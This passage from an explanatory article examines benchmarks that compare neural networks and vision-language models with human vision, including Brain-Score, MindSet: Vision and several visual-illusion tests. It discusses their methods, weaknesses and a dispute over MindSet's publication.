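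By 2026, Brain-Score also covered language models, and researchers were using its data and networks in their own tests. The MIT page lists an August 2026 conference paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues about networks that do well on one of Brain-Score's Gestalt benchmarks. According to its title, these networks do not support human-like Gestalt processing, which is the grouping of separate elements into a whole. If that is right, adding images from psychology is not enough, because a network can score well on them without grouping elements as people do. The page also lists a paper from the same month that proposes tolerance to changes in an object's size as "a mechanistic test" of models.

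### Brain-Score and the scintillating grid

If Brain-Score and illusions both measured how closely a network resembles human vision, networks with high Brain-Scores should tend to show more human-like illusions. Kraus and colleagues chose their 51 networks from the Brain-Score list to check this. Of these networks, 41 responded to the scintillating grid as if its white discs contained black smudges.

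They based the strength of the response on the drop after the peak, as Sun and Dekel had, but added up the drop over all darker shades before subtracting the controls. The strength of the illusion correlated at −0.15 with Brain-Score and at −0.06 with accuracy on ImageNet photographs. No network had both a high Brain-Score and a strong illusion.

A correlation of −0.15 means that one measure accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. With 51 networks, the data are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.41 and 0.13, which rules out a strong positive relationship but doesn't establish a negative one. This range is probably too narrow, because many of the networks belong to the same families and so are not independent.

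A network's architecture seemed to matter more than either score. Seven of the ten pure transformers, which have no convolutional filters, had no strong illusion-like response. This is a better lead than the overall correlation, because researchers could train transformers and convolutional networks on the same images and see whether the difference remains.

Kraus and colleagues conclude that Brain-Score may be incomplete. That is likely, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They measured only the layer just before the output, while the human illusion may arise at an early stage of vision. They also had no human data, so they could not tell which of the networks' quite different patterns of activity is closest to human perception. The low correlation between the two tests shows that they measure different things, but not which is the better guide to human vision.

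### MindSet: Vision

MindSet: Vision addresses the complaint about averages more directly. Each of its 30 image sets reproduces a psychological finding with a stated human result, using conditions that differ in a chosen respect. Most of the ready-made sets contain around 5,000 images per condition, and researchers can generate more with different sizes, colours or angles.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the findings. Brain-Score has tested 13 of these networks. All 13 rank high, and two were at the top of both its neural and its behavioural rankings. The table combines the main results with the analysis of every layer.

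| Experiment | What people show | What the networks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | The line with outward fins looks longer. | Mostly absent. One transformer had the human pattern in its middle layers. |
| Ebbinghaus illusion | A circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. | Mixed. The network that best separated the two versions had the effect reversed. |
| Jastrow illusion | The lower of two identical stacked arcs looks longer. | Present in a majority, but some estimates were about ten times the true size. No systematic effect across layers. |
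| Amodal completion | A partly hidden shape looks like a whole one. | Present in most networks, but very small and inconsistent across layers. |
| Types of shape change | Bending a straight edge is more noticeable than bending a curved edge further. | A small effect at the best layer. Elsewhere the conditions largely overlapped. |
| Relations between parts | Moving a part from above another to below it is more noticeable than a shift that keeps their order. | Absent. |
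| Splitting an object | An object split where its parts meet looks more like the original than one cut through a part. | Present in many networks, mainly for unfamiliar shapes. |
| Drawings with depth | Shapes are easier to tell apart when added lines make them look solid. | Absent or reversed. |
| Altered drawings | People recognise over 90 per cent of silhouettes and of drawings made from lines, dots or textures. | Well below people, especially for dots and textures. |

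The amodal completion experiment shows how a control can separate two explanations. One image contains a square partly covered by a disc. In the control image, nothing covers the square, but it has a notch the same shape as the covered part. A network that compares only visible outlines should treat the two squares as about equally similar to a whole square. A network that completes the hidden part should treat the covered square as more similar. On average, the networks did treat the covered square as more similar, as humans do, but the difference was so small that Biscione and colleagues doubt that the networks have a systematic completion process.

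The Müller-Lyer set is less informative about the process, because scattering the fins can show only that their position matters, which every theory predicts. To test Gregory's explanation against averaging, a researcher would have to add figures for which the two predict different lengths.

### The layer with the largest effect

Biscione and colleagues take their main results from the layer of each network with the largest difference between conditions, although they themselves call this choice uninformative. They made it because it resembles Brain-Score's practice and would be familiar to their readers. They also think it favors the networks, since even the largest effects in the human direction did not resemble human perception.

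Choosing the layer with the largest difference does not always favor the network. A layer may have the largest difference because its decoder is unreliable, as in the worked example with four layers. DeiT3-large, the transformer with the human Müller-Lyer pattern in its middle layers, also had a steep rise in errors at its final layer. Anyone using only this rule could pick an unreliable layer and miss the more plausible result.

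Statistical significance does not solve this problem. Each test treated thousands of very similar images as if they were participants, so nearly all the comparisons were highly significant, some in the human direction and some in the opposite one. Standardised effect sizes were also large, because the responses varied little.

The failure to find the Müller-Lyer illusion is therefore weak evidence that the networks lack it. Most decoders trained on scattered fins did not generalize to the intact figure, and Biscione and colleagues suggest that the decoders may have been too simple or had too little training. A better decoder might settle whether the networks have the illusion. The networks' poor recognition of dotted and textured drawings is stronger evidence that they differ from people, because it is measured from their own labels, without a decoder.

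Tangtartharakul and Storrs, cited by Biscione and colleagues, used 22 of the toolbox's 30 experiments to test models that answer in words (VLMs, including GPT-4o). The models did much better than earlier networks on silhouettes, dots and textures, but they failed to match people on many simpler visual tasks. The study did not include the illusions.

### Why MindSet has no human data

MindSet contains no measurements of how people respond to its images. Biscione and colleagues accept that such data would be useful, but argue that researchers can already check whether a network shows the human effects, because the direction of each effect in people is well known and robust. They add that a single set of human data might not replicate, and that it might encourage researchers to compete for the best score on that set instead of designing new experiments on the same effect.

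The last concern is reasonable, given how the Brain-Score rankings work. But without human data, a benchmark can test little more than the direction of a bias. Researchers can reject a network's judgement that an arc is ten times its true length without measuring people, but they need human measurements to decide whether a bias of 5 per cent or 20 per cent is closer to the human illusion in a particular drawing. Human measurements matter even more when a researcher changes the settings, because the new figure may no longer produce the illusion in people. Biscione and colleagues advise researchers to check that it does.

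*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It builds four tests of visual grouping from published experiments, reusing the original images and human responses. This lets researchers compare networks and people on the same items, but it limits the tests to the images used in earlier studies. A benchmark could combine the two approaches by measuring people on a few settings from MindSet and collecting new data whenever a hypothesis predicts a result for other settings.

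### The dispute over publication

According to Bowers, one of the toolbox's authors, NeurIPS rejected the MindSet paper twice and ICLR rejected it once. He quotes an objection from the reviews that, even after testing models on these experiments, "it remains unclear what we should do or not do to improve" them. He sees this as part of a wider preference among reviewers and editors for studies that report similarities between networks and people. The reviewers may have had other reasons, and one side's account with a single quoted sentence is not enough to judge whether the rejections were fair.

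The objection is partly right. If a network fails to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, the cause could be its training images, its task, its design or the decoder, and the MindSet results do not indicate which. A benchmark with rival hypotheses would be more useful to someone trying to build a better model, because each pattern of failure would suggest a different change.

The objection is a much weaker reason for rejecting the paper, though, because a test can show that a model is wrong without showing how to repair it. Bowers and colleagues make the same complaint about Brain-Score, where a gap between a network's score and the noise ceiling doesn't show what to change. A failure in a controlled experiment usually narrows the possibilities more than such a gap does, as it did when experiments showed that the networks relied on texture.

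In the post Bowers was commenting on, Deborah Mayo recommends calling such failures "falsifying results" rather than "negative results". A falsifying result counts directly against a claim, while a negative result often means only that a study failed to find an effect. Some of MindSet's findings, such as the networks' insensitivity to relations between parts, should be called falsifying. The Müller-Lyer finding shouldn't be yet, because the measurement may have failed.

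### What the other illusion benchmarks can separate

BRI3L, the collection of brightness illusions, tests whether a network can locate the affected part of a picture, but not whether it misjudges that part's shade. Biscione and colleagues say that people validated the images, which makes the labels more trustworthy. To link the benchmark to a mechanism, researchers would need to measure the shade the network assigns to each patch and add images for which theories of brightness make different predictions.

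GVIL, the benchmark from the 2023 study by Zhang, Pan and colleagues, covers five types of illusion, some of colour and some of geometry. It also presents the objects outside the illusion, so it can separate a model that responds to the figure from one that can't compare two objects at all. Its results can't show whether the figure distorted the model's comparison or triggered a familiar answer.

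IllusionVQA counts the physically accurate answer as correct, so a wrong answer may reflect a human-like illusion, poor vision or a memorised description of how the figure looks. A correct answer may also be memorised, for example that the lines in a well-known illusion are equal. VIA-Bench, the multiple-choice test by Hou and colleagues, also tests models without the picture, which identifies questions that are easy to guess, such as those about motion in still images. This check cannot show whether a model that receives the picture compares the targets or recognises the illusion and gives a memorised answer. Both benchmarks would benefit from figures that look like the illusions but whose targets really differ, as in VI-Probe.

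The newest of these tests, *GestaltBench* (2026), has 3,613 items that require combining separate elements to recognise a target. The best of 11 VLMs recognised 29.69 per cent of the targets, compared with 66.43 per cent for people, although the models answered 74 to 81 per cent of the control questions correctly. The gap remained with more direct questions, and *GestaltBench* concludes that the failures are "mechanism-specific". The controls make a general inability to answer questions about pictures an unlikely explanation, and the direct questions do the same for vague wording. But only seven people took part, and poor performance on one kind of grouping does not identify the step that failed. A model might not detect the elements, might detect them without joining them, or might join them and still fail to name the result. Asking it to count the elements, trace the outline and match the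 shape to a drawing would help tell these failures apart.
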